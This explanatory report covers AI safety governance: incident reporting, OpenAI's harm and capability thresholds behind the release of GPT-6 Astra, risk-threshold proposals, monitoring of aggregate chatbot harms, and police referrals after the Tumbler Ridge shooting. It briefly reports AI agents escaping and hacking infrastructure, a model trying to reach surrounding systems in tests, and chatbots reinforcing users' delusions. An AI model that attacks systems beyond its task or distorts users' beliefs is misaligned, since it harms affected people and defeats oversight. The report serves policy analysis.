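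California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on November 16. He claims that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

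The state considered the incident bad enough for a lawsuit but did not require a report of it. These positions are consistent, because what counts as serious depends on the response, and a court can look at a company's conduct without counting casualties. But one would normally expect a short confidential report to have a lower threshold than a lawsuit.

The lawsuit also doesn't make up for the gap in reporting. Bonta could investigate the Hugging Face hack because it was public knowledge. If a developer doesn't disclose a similar escape and no outsider notices it, prosecutors will have nothing to investigate. In the RubyGems case, the agents' activity became public only when independent researchers revealed it, about four months after it happened.

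## How much harm should stop the release of an AI model

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they can measure the harm it would cause, so they reason in steps. They choose a level of harm they would not accept, describe a scenario in which a model leads to it, and work out what ability the model would need. Then they test for that ability and, if they find it, add safeguards or delay the release. Someone has to judge what is serious at every step, including the steps that look purely technical.

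### From a level of harm to a release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publicly documented these steps for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the harm threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms in other ways.

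OpenAI tracks a severe harm only if AI could plausibly cause it and there is a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be new, meaning that people couldn't already cause it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions exclude some very serious harms. For example, OpenAI doesn't track nuclear weapons the way it tracks biological ones, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which it judged not to fit the criteria. The three categories it now tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

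For cyberattacks, OpenAI's worst scenario is that people acting alone use a model to break into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own. The company sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk. A model is "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, such as the volume of ordinary cyberattacks, and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI thus ranks new kinds of danger above increases in existing ones, although a large enough increase in ordinary attacks on hospitals could do more harm than one unprecedented attack.

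A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating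 system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. That seems reasonable, but someone had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system implied success against "many" critical systems.

OpenAI acted more than three weeks before that conclusion, announcing on August 7 that it could not rule out critical capabilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). This treats missing a critical capability as much worse than raising a false alarm.

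The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it is supposed to halt further development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer, but some Astra training continued under stricter controls. One possible defense is that OpenAI had not yet classed Astra as Critical and was specifying the new safeguards as it went. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite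 was still in progress.

The last judgment is whether the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. That is a reason for further layers of protection. OpenAI also monitors accounts, automatically stops suspicious activity and limits who can use the most advanced functions.

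The company also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra's true rate is zero. If the company ran 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

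OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

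Crossing even the highest threshold therefore delayed Astra's release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. It estimated that its new monitoring of training and testing added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### How the companies define severe harm

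OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), uses a much lower level of harm. It explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets no numerical level of harm in the version that took effect in July 2026, and neither does Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025.

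| Framework | Harm of concern | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Systemic risk" | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Catastrophic risk", such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems | None, but a comparison with COVID-19 for new chemical and biological weapons |
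| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe harm" | None |

An attack that killed 500 people would count under OpenAI's legal framework but would not reach severe harm under the company's own framework. Yet the two frameworks describe the relevant abilities in almost the same words. The top cybersecurity tier in the legal framework matches the Critical threshold that Astra crossed, and the middle tier for biological weapons matches the High threshold. Less capable models can presumably cause smaller disasters, so one would expect the framework with the lower level of harm to set a stricter test for models.

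OpenAI's two levels of harm differ by a factor of at least 40 in deaths (2,000 against 50), yet lead to nearly the same capability thresholds. The two levels may require the same abilities, since someone who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000, depending on how they release it. Or OpenAI may not have derived the thresholds from the casualty figures. Either way, changing those figures would probably affect releases less than changing what counts as "meaningful" help to a "novice", the terms that define the High threshold for biological weapons.

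Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deals with SB 53's numbers in separate documents. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is more specific, covering weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people, or worse. People could disagree about whether a real event meets OpenAI's standard of harm to thousands of people, Anthropic's standard of global destabilisation, or both. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, which would meet OpenAI's definition, but historians would have to judge whether they also destabilised global systems.

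The companies also differ in what happens at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, but it doesn't specify tests in advance. Anthropic also publishes reports on whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

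That gives Anthropic more room to respond to unforeseen evidence, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a particular release broke the rules. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Specific thresholds can also require subjective judgment. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out this capability was increasingly difficult and dependent on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

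In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind leave it to society to set the exact threshold for severe harm. This is reasonable, because a company has no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should tolerate. But someone at the company still has to decide whether to release each model. Without a stated threshold, that person will use a private one, which outsiders can't compare with what society would have chosen.

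### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

None of these frameworks states how likely a disaster has to be before a model becomes unacceptable. A risk threshold would, because it combines severity with likelihood. A capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold, based on what a model can do.

The UK sets two risk thresholds for nuclear sites. The risk is unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because of a site, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A site with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 can therefore run, but its operator has to keep looking for improvements that are worth their cost. As in drug safety, the regulators settle the clear cases in advance and leave the middle range to judgment.

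These numbers limit the risk to each individual, so AI developers couldn't simply copy them. A nuclear site mainly endangers people who live near it, but a widely available AI model could endanger almost anyone. If each of 8 billion people had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of dying because of a model, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. Each person's risk would be broadly acceptable by nuclear standards, but the expected toll would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm every year. A risk threshold for AI would need to limit the total as well, for example by capping the annual probability of an incident that kills more than 1,000 people.

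The greater difficulty is that nobody can yet calculate such a probability well enough. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, and use operating records to estimate how often many of these failures happen. An AI developer would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse a model, how often they will get past its safeguards, and how often its help will turn a failed attack into a successful one.

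Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. Each has a 0.1 to 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and each group that does has a 0.1 to 5 percent chance of carrying out an attack that would not have happened without the model. At the low end, the expected number of extra attacks is 100 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. At the high end, it is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year, or one every four years. These estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, but the two nuclear limits differ by a factor of only 100. A regulator with a similar pair of limits might be unable to tell whether the model was clearly safe or clearly unacceptable.

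Developers can narrow some of these ranges by measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests and by running trials to see how much it helps novices. The number of future attackers and their skill are much harder to estimate, partly because attackers adapt to safeguards. New models also bring new abilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus. In established risk management, developers choose their criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risks,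 but a criterion is of limited use if nobody can check whether a product meets it.

Capability thresholds avoid this problem because a developer can test a model's abilities now, but they leave out facts that greatly affect risk. Suppose two equally capable models can find unknown flaws in critical software. One is available only to 100 vetted security companies, and anyone can download the other. Both cross the same capability threshold, although the downloadable one is far more dangerous. OpenAI's framework considers access later, when the company judges the safeguards, so it still relies on an estimate of likelihood. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers who use capability thresholds still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, but do so implicitly.

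### The Berkeley recommendations

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, later recommended thresholds that are "good, not perfect", set cautiously while the evidence is poor. They propose, for example, that a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful for planning and carrying out an attack than sources such as the internet and scientific literature.

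Their most practical recommendation is to leave a margin of safety by setting the threshold where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because users can train such models further and the developer can't withdraw them.

A margin can also allow for uncertainty in the test. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 15, and the threshold is 10 points. The model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if they use the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend further testing with a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. This gives the developer a reason to run a large trial,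 since a small one usually leaves a wide interval.

They also warn against setting the threshold so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable. A very large trial can detect a tiny effect, and a developer who expected to be punished for finding one would have a reason not to look. Small increases in harm should instead lead to closer investigation.

Their most controversial recommendation is that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because people can get round nearly all of them with clever prompts or further training. That would be hard to reconcile with Astra's release, which depended on safeguards. The evidence since then partly supports both sides. Astra refuses far more harmful requests than its predecessor did, but it still complied with about one in twelve in OpenAI's tests. Ignoring safeguards makes good sense for a downloadable model, but it would leave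 out relevant information for one that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can monitor use and cut off access.

Raman and colleagues also want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Developers could check this much as Haustein and colleagues checked the health regulations, by giving several independent teams the same test results and asking each whether the model has crossed the threshold. Many of the Berkeley proposals don't yet meet this standard because they depend on words such as "substantially" and "sufficient", and some of the sample thresholds still have *x* and *y* where the numbers should be. Raman and colleagues call their work a template and want governments, developers and affected communities to settle the details together.

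They don't think companies should set these thresholds alone, because companies may be willing to accept a different level of risk than the public. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. Risk tolerance also varies between countries, since damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one.

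### How the baseline can change the verdict

Whether a model is "substantially more useful" depends heavily on what it is compared with. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, which is the risk that would exist without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 18 percent with AI models already on the market, and 20 percent with a new model. If the threshold is an increase of 10 percentage points, the new model exceeds it when compared with the 2021 tools (15 points) but not when compared with existing models (2 points). Two assessors who agree on the threshold and every test result could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they chose different baselines.

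The companies compare new models against different baselines. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Help that people could already get from a 2023 model therefore counts towards the danger in OpenAI's comparison but not in Anthropic's.

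If developers compare each model with the latest ones available, the baseline rises with every release. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. In the example, four releases that each raised novices' success rate by 8 points would take it from 5 percent to 37 percent, without any model exceeding the 10-point limit. The problem is worst for downloadable models, because nobody can take them back if the total risk turns out to be too high.

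A fixed baseline prevents this, but the longer it stays fixed, the more models will cross the threshold without adding much to the danger. If anyone can already download a model that is nearly as capable, holding back a new one does little to stop attackers and denies its benefits to everyone else.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to classify a model and a moving one to decide how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition is the most useful, because once a dangerous model is widely available, the risk added by almost any further release can seem small. But it still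 allows safeguards to weaken over time, as long as OpenAI remains slightly more protective than its least careful competitor.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest standards alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. This could be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the total risk may be more than any of them would have accepted at the start. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. A regulator in that position could hold every company to the same baseline, so none could cite a competitor's release as a reason to lower its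 standards.

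## Gradual harms and users in danger: when to intervene

Reporting rules and release gates deal with events at a particular moment, such as a theft of model weights or a product launch. They work badly when one cause produces many harms that are each too small to report, or when a harm is ongoing and spread over many people, with no clear start and no single event to report.

### Adding up small harms

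Two of the ten incidents in the stress test by Gomez and colleagues show how hard it is to decide when to intervene. In one, thousands of users of the chatbot Grok separately made sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of real people, including children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 an hour. The other incident was psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Reports have linked this harm to hospital stays and deaths.

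A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 on the framework's five-level severity scale, below the threshold of 4. A single conversation is even harder to rate, because nobody can tell whether that user would have become ill without it. Anyone assessing these cases one at a time would have escalated none of them. California's law has the same weakness, because it has no provision for adding incidents together.

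After the researchers grouped the cases by root cause, both groups still scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none. The scale has no good description of severe distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. The researchers escalated both groups anyway, and elsewhere in the paper they rated the deepfakes level 4 or 5 in aggregate.

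It would probably be better to rewrite the scale's anchors, the descriptions that define each level, to include the number of people affected than to treat three level 3 ratings as equal to one level 4. Distress, dependence and loss of dignity may be different descriptions of the same injury, which such a rule would count three times. If Grok had kept up its peak rate for a full day, it would have made about 160,000 images, which few people would call a moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues also suggest a higher rating when the people affected are especially vulnerable, such as children in deepfakes or a user with psychosis whose delusions a chatbot reinforces.

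Grouping the deepfakes as one incident makes sense because they came from one feature of one product, which one company could change. Psychological harm involves several companies' chatbots and has no obvious beginning or end. If a framework treats it as one worldwide incident, the conditions for escalation are always met and people will soon ignore the constant alerts, but if the framework leaves it out, nobody will be alerted.

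### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Both companies have published estimates of how common such problems are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

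| Company | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
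| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort value judgments | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort actions | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) |

Gomez and colleagues misreport the first figure, writing that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI's 0.07 percent excludes suicidal thinking, which OpenAI counts separately and finds about twice as often. With roughly 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, about 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. Some people are in both groups, so the combined total was between 1.2 and 1.8 million.

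These figures include many people who would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some who may have been better off for the conversation, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

Anthropic's figures also measure risk more than confirmed harm, because the researchers could see only what people typed. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and they think the true rate is probably higher, since people rarely return to tell a chatbot what happened next. Gomez and colleagues found that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That finding comes from a different set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, and it covers moderate as well as severe cases. Anthropic can't explain the rise, which may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

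### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a share of users and Anthropic's 0.076 percent is a share of conversations, so their similarity is a coincidence. The choice of unit matters a great deal. In OpenAI's data, signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07 percent of users but in only 0.01 percent of messages. If each Claude user had 20 conversations a week, and each conversation had an independent 0.076 percent chance of being severe, about 1.5 percent of users would have at least one severe conversation a week. The real share is probably lower, because severe conversations are likely to be concentrated among fewer people.

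The companies also measured different things. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while Anthropic mostly looked at the effect the chatbot's replies could have. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the chatbot calmly disagrees and suggests a doctor, OpenAI would count him, but Anthropic would see no potential for the reply to distort his beliefs. If a healthy user decides from vague symptoms that she has a rare disease, and the chatbot agrees without caveats, OpenAI wouldn't count her, but Anthropic gives this as an example of a severe case. A company could therefore halve one rate without changing the other.

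### Tolerance-based monitoring

Gomez and colleagues propose handling standing conditions roughly as banks handle fraud. A large bank loses some money to fraud every day, so it compares losses with their usual level and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. Declaring an emergency each time would achieve nothing. Applying this approach to chatbots would take three steps.

First, developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that "severe" means the same thing at every company. Banks could monitor their operational losses this way only after they had agreed on types of loss and reported them consistently. Second, each developer measures continuously for long enough to establish a baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published only snapshots. Third, they decide how far a rate may move before someone has to act. The trigger could be a sudden jump, a sustained rise or the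 crossing of a fixed limit for a particular harm.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of one million conversations every week and finds an average of 760 severe ones, which is the rate Anthropic found for distorted beliefs. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √760 ≈ 28. If the tolerance is three standard deviations, the developer must report any week with more than 844 severe conversations (760 + 3 × 28). Chance would produce such a week about once in 14 years. One week, after an update to the model, the count is 920, so the developer reports it and investigates the update. The rate has risen only from 0.076 to 0.092 percent, which nobody would notice by reading individual conversations. But in a service with 100 million conversations a day, that increase means 16,000 more severe ones a day.

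The sample has to be large. With 10,000 conversations a week, the developer would expect about 8 severe ones, and the rate would have to double before the count passed the limit.

A slow rise needs a different rule, one that uses a fixed baseline. If the rate grows by 2 percent a month and the developer resets the baseline every month, no single change will look abnormal, yet after two years the rate will be 61 percent higher. If the baseline stayed at 760, the increase would trigger a report in the sixth month.

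Changes in measurement can also look like changes in harm. Suppose 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The measured rate will be 0.17 percent. If engineers halve the number of wrong flags, it falls to 0.12 percent, although nobody's health has improved. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change its figures and that future figures may not be comparable. A developer that changes its detector would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

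### Can a baseline make a steady harm look acceptable?

If companies must report only rises above their own baseline, a high but steady rate of harm can go unreported. In the example, 760 severe conversations per million never trigger a report. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 76,000 a day and nearly 28 million a year. A much safer competitor with a baseline of 76 per million would have to report a rise to 103, even though its chatbot would still be about seven times safer. A company that launches a bad product and never improves it would file the fewest reports. If its number of users doubles while the rate stays the same, twice as many people are at risk and the company still doesn't have to report it.

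OpenAI's experience shows why a regulator shouldn't treat the existing rate as natural. The company estimates that an update in autumn 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent, compared with the version it had released that August. A regulator that set its baseline in August would have treated those replies as normal, even though the company could prevent most of them within months.

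Gomez and colleagues cite another financial precedent that partly answers the objection. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance at what point a disruption becomes intolerable, an absolute limit that doesn't depend on what is usual. A chatbot regulator could combine such a ceiling with a baseline, but people will still disagree about how many severe conversations are too many. It would be less contentious to lower the baseline after each improvement and require developers to keep reducing harm as far as is reasonably practicable, as operators of British nuclear sites must when their risks fall in the middle range. Regulators could enforce that without first agreeing on an acceptable number of severe conversations.

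### When to alert the police

Monitoring rates doesn't help a company decide what to do about one user who may be about to hurt someone. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was that it might contact the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The policy sets a severity threshold, but it also requires that the harm be imminent and that someone other than the user be in danger.

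OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews flagged conversations. After automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, reviewers use structured criteria to assess the risk. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

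OpenAI handles suicide differently, even though death is the most severe harm a threshold can cover. It directs users to crisis lines but does not automatically refer them to the police, to respect their privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The number of users is another reason for caution, since no emergency service could respond to more than a million people a week. The threshold for intervening is lower for teenagers. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent of possible signs of serious self-harm. It shares only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). In April 2026, the company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact.

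One user clearly met the standard for a police referral. In March 2026 a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park and claimed to have bought guns, although his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had named a victim, a method and a date, which is more than most dangerous users are likely to do.

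Anthropic also reports some users to the police. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two such reports within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case of a user below the threshold is the 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and Global News reports that the company told the police about the account only after the shooting.

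O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers considered a ban and a referral. They banned the user but did not find "credible and imminent planning". The same person later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

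The reviewers at OpenAI had to judge whether a mass shooting was likely and imminent. A more precise definition of serious harm would not have helped them, because no one there doubted that a mass shooting is serious.

OpenAI has since made those parts of the test more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, and that it had begun refining them "several months ago". This suggests that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria before the shooting but had not applied the new ones to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the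 past year. That seems sensible whenever a company lowers a threshold of this kind.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call" to Canada's federal police could have prevented the attack (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This may be true, but the police would have had to find grounds to act more than seven months before the attack. The province also considers only the account that turned out to matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 banned accounts a year look equally worrying and that one belongs to a future killer. By the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, OpenAI should refer them all if a missed attack is at least 5,000 times as bad as a needless referral. Many people would accept that ratio for an attack that killed eight. But referring them all would also mean 4,999 needless police inquiries a year, some into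 people in a mental health crisis.

Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should be more open about their standards instead of reporting more users. Outsiders have little information so far. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and how many referrals proved justified.

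Outsiders also cannot check the original decision. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*), and the company is contesting a privacy regulator's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). In November a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is right, Gomez and colleagues' decision to discard the case should be reconsidered, because they saw ChatGPT as a missed chance to detect the attack and not as one of its causes.

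A company can set a lower threshold for milder responses. OpenAI is withdrawing practical details about weapons from all teenage users, including those who show no violent intent, and Rijo reports that the company can end chats fixated on violence. If it gets one of these decisions wrong, a user loses some information or a conversation, which is much less serious than a visit from the police.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

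OpenAI relies on experts in difficult cases, which raises the question of how far such experts agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, though it is indirect because the study covered ratings of chatbots' replies, not of users. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts and gave them to four AI models. After a 90-minute training session on the rating scales, three certified psychiatrists each rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

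Agreement was poor on every factor. The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single rater. The researchers regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clarity about the AI's limits | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Clinical correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 |
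| Active listening | 0.295 |

The psychiatrists agreed less about harm than about whether a reply showed good listening. Averaging all three sets of ratings raised the figure for severity of harm to only 0.406.

According to the paper's summary, replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most, but its results show slightly more disagreement over replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those replies differed from their average by 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. These gaps are modest on a five-point scale. The correlations are low partly because most replies got similar scores, so small differences between raters outweighed the differences between replies. Kappa has the same weakness when serious events are rare.

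The psychiatrists really did disagree when they rated how clear the chatbot was about its limits. One wanted it to state that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second rated 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training wouldn't resolve such differences, because they come from different philosophies of care. A rule on whether the disclaimer is required would make these ratings match, but it wouldn't settle whether the disclaimer helps a distressed person.

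The harm ratings are harder to interpret because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high harm scores as signs of greater danger. The strictest psychiatrist gave average scores above 4.7 on both harm factors, which could mean that this person considered the replies either nearly harmless or very dangerous. The study is also small, and the psychiatrists rated isolated replies without knowing the patient's history or what happened next.

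OpenAI reports better agreement among its own clinicians, who reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. This may be less reassuring than it looks, because raw agreement includes agreement by chance, and OpenAI doesn't give the approval rate needed to correct for it. If clinicians approve of half the replies, 74 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If they approve of 80 percent, chance alone produces 68 percent agreement and kappa falls to 0.19, about as low as the psychiatrists' figures.

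Narrower criteria seem to help raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write specific criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and raters who applied them reached substantial agreement. But the raters were not clinicians. They may have agreed because they followed the written criteria, whereas experienced psychiatrists would have brought in their own views of good care.

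Jafari and colleagues suggest that where experts disagree about a kind of reply, the chatbot should behave more cautiously or a person should review the conversation. That way, nobody has to decide which expert is right. But the experts disagreed most over psychosis and suicide, and more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of one or the other, so human reviewers could read only a small fraction of those conversations.

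## What structured questioning of experts reveals

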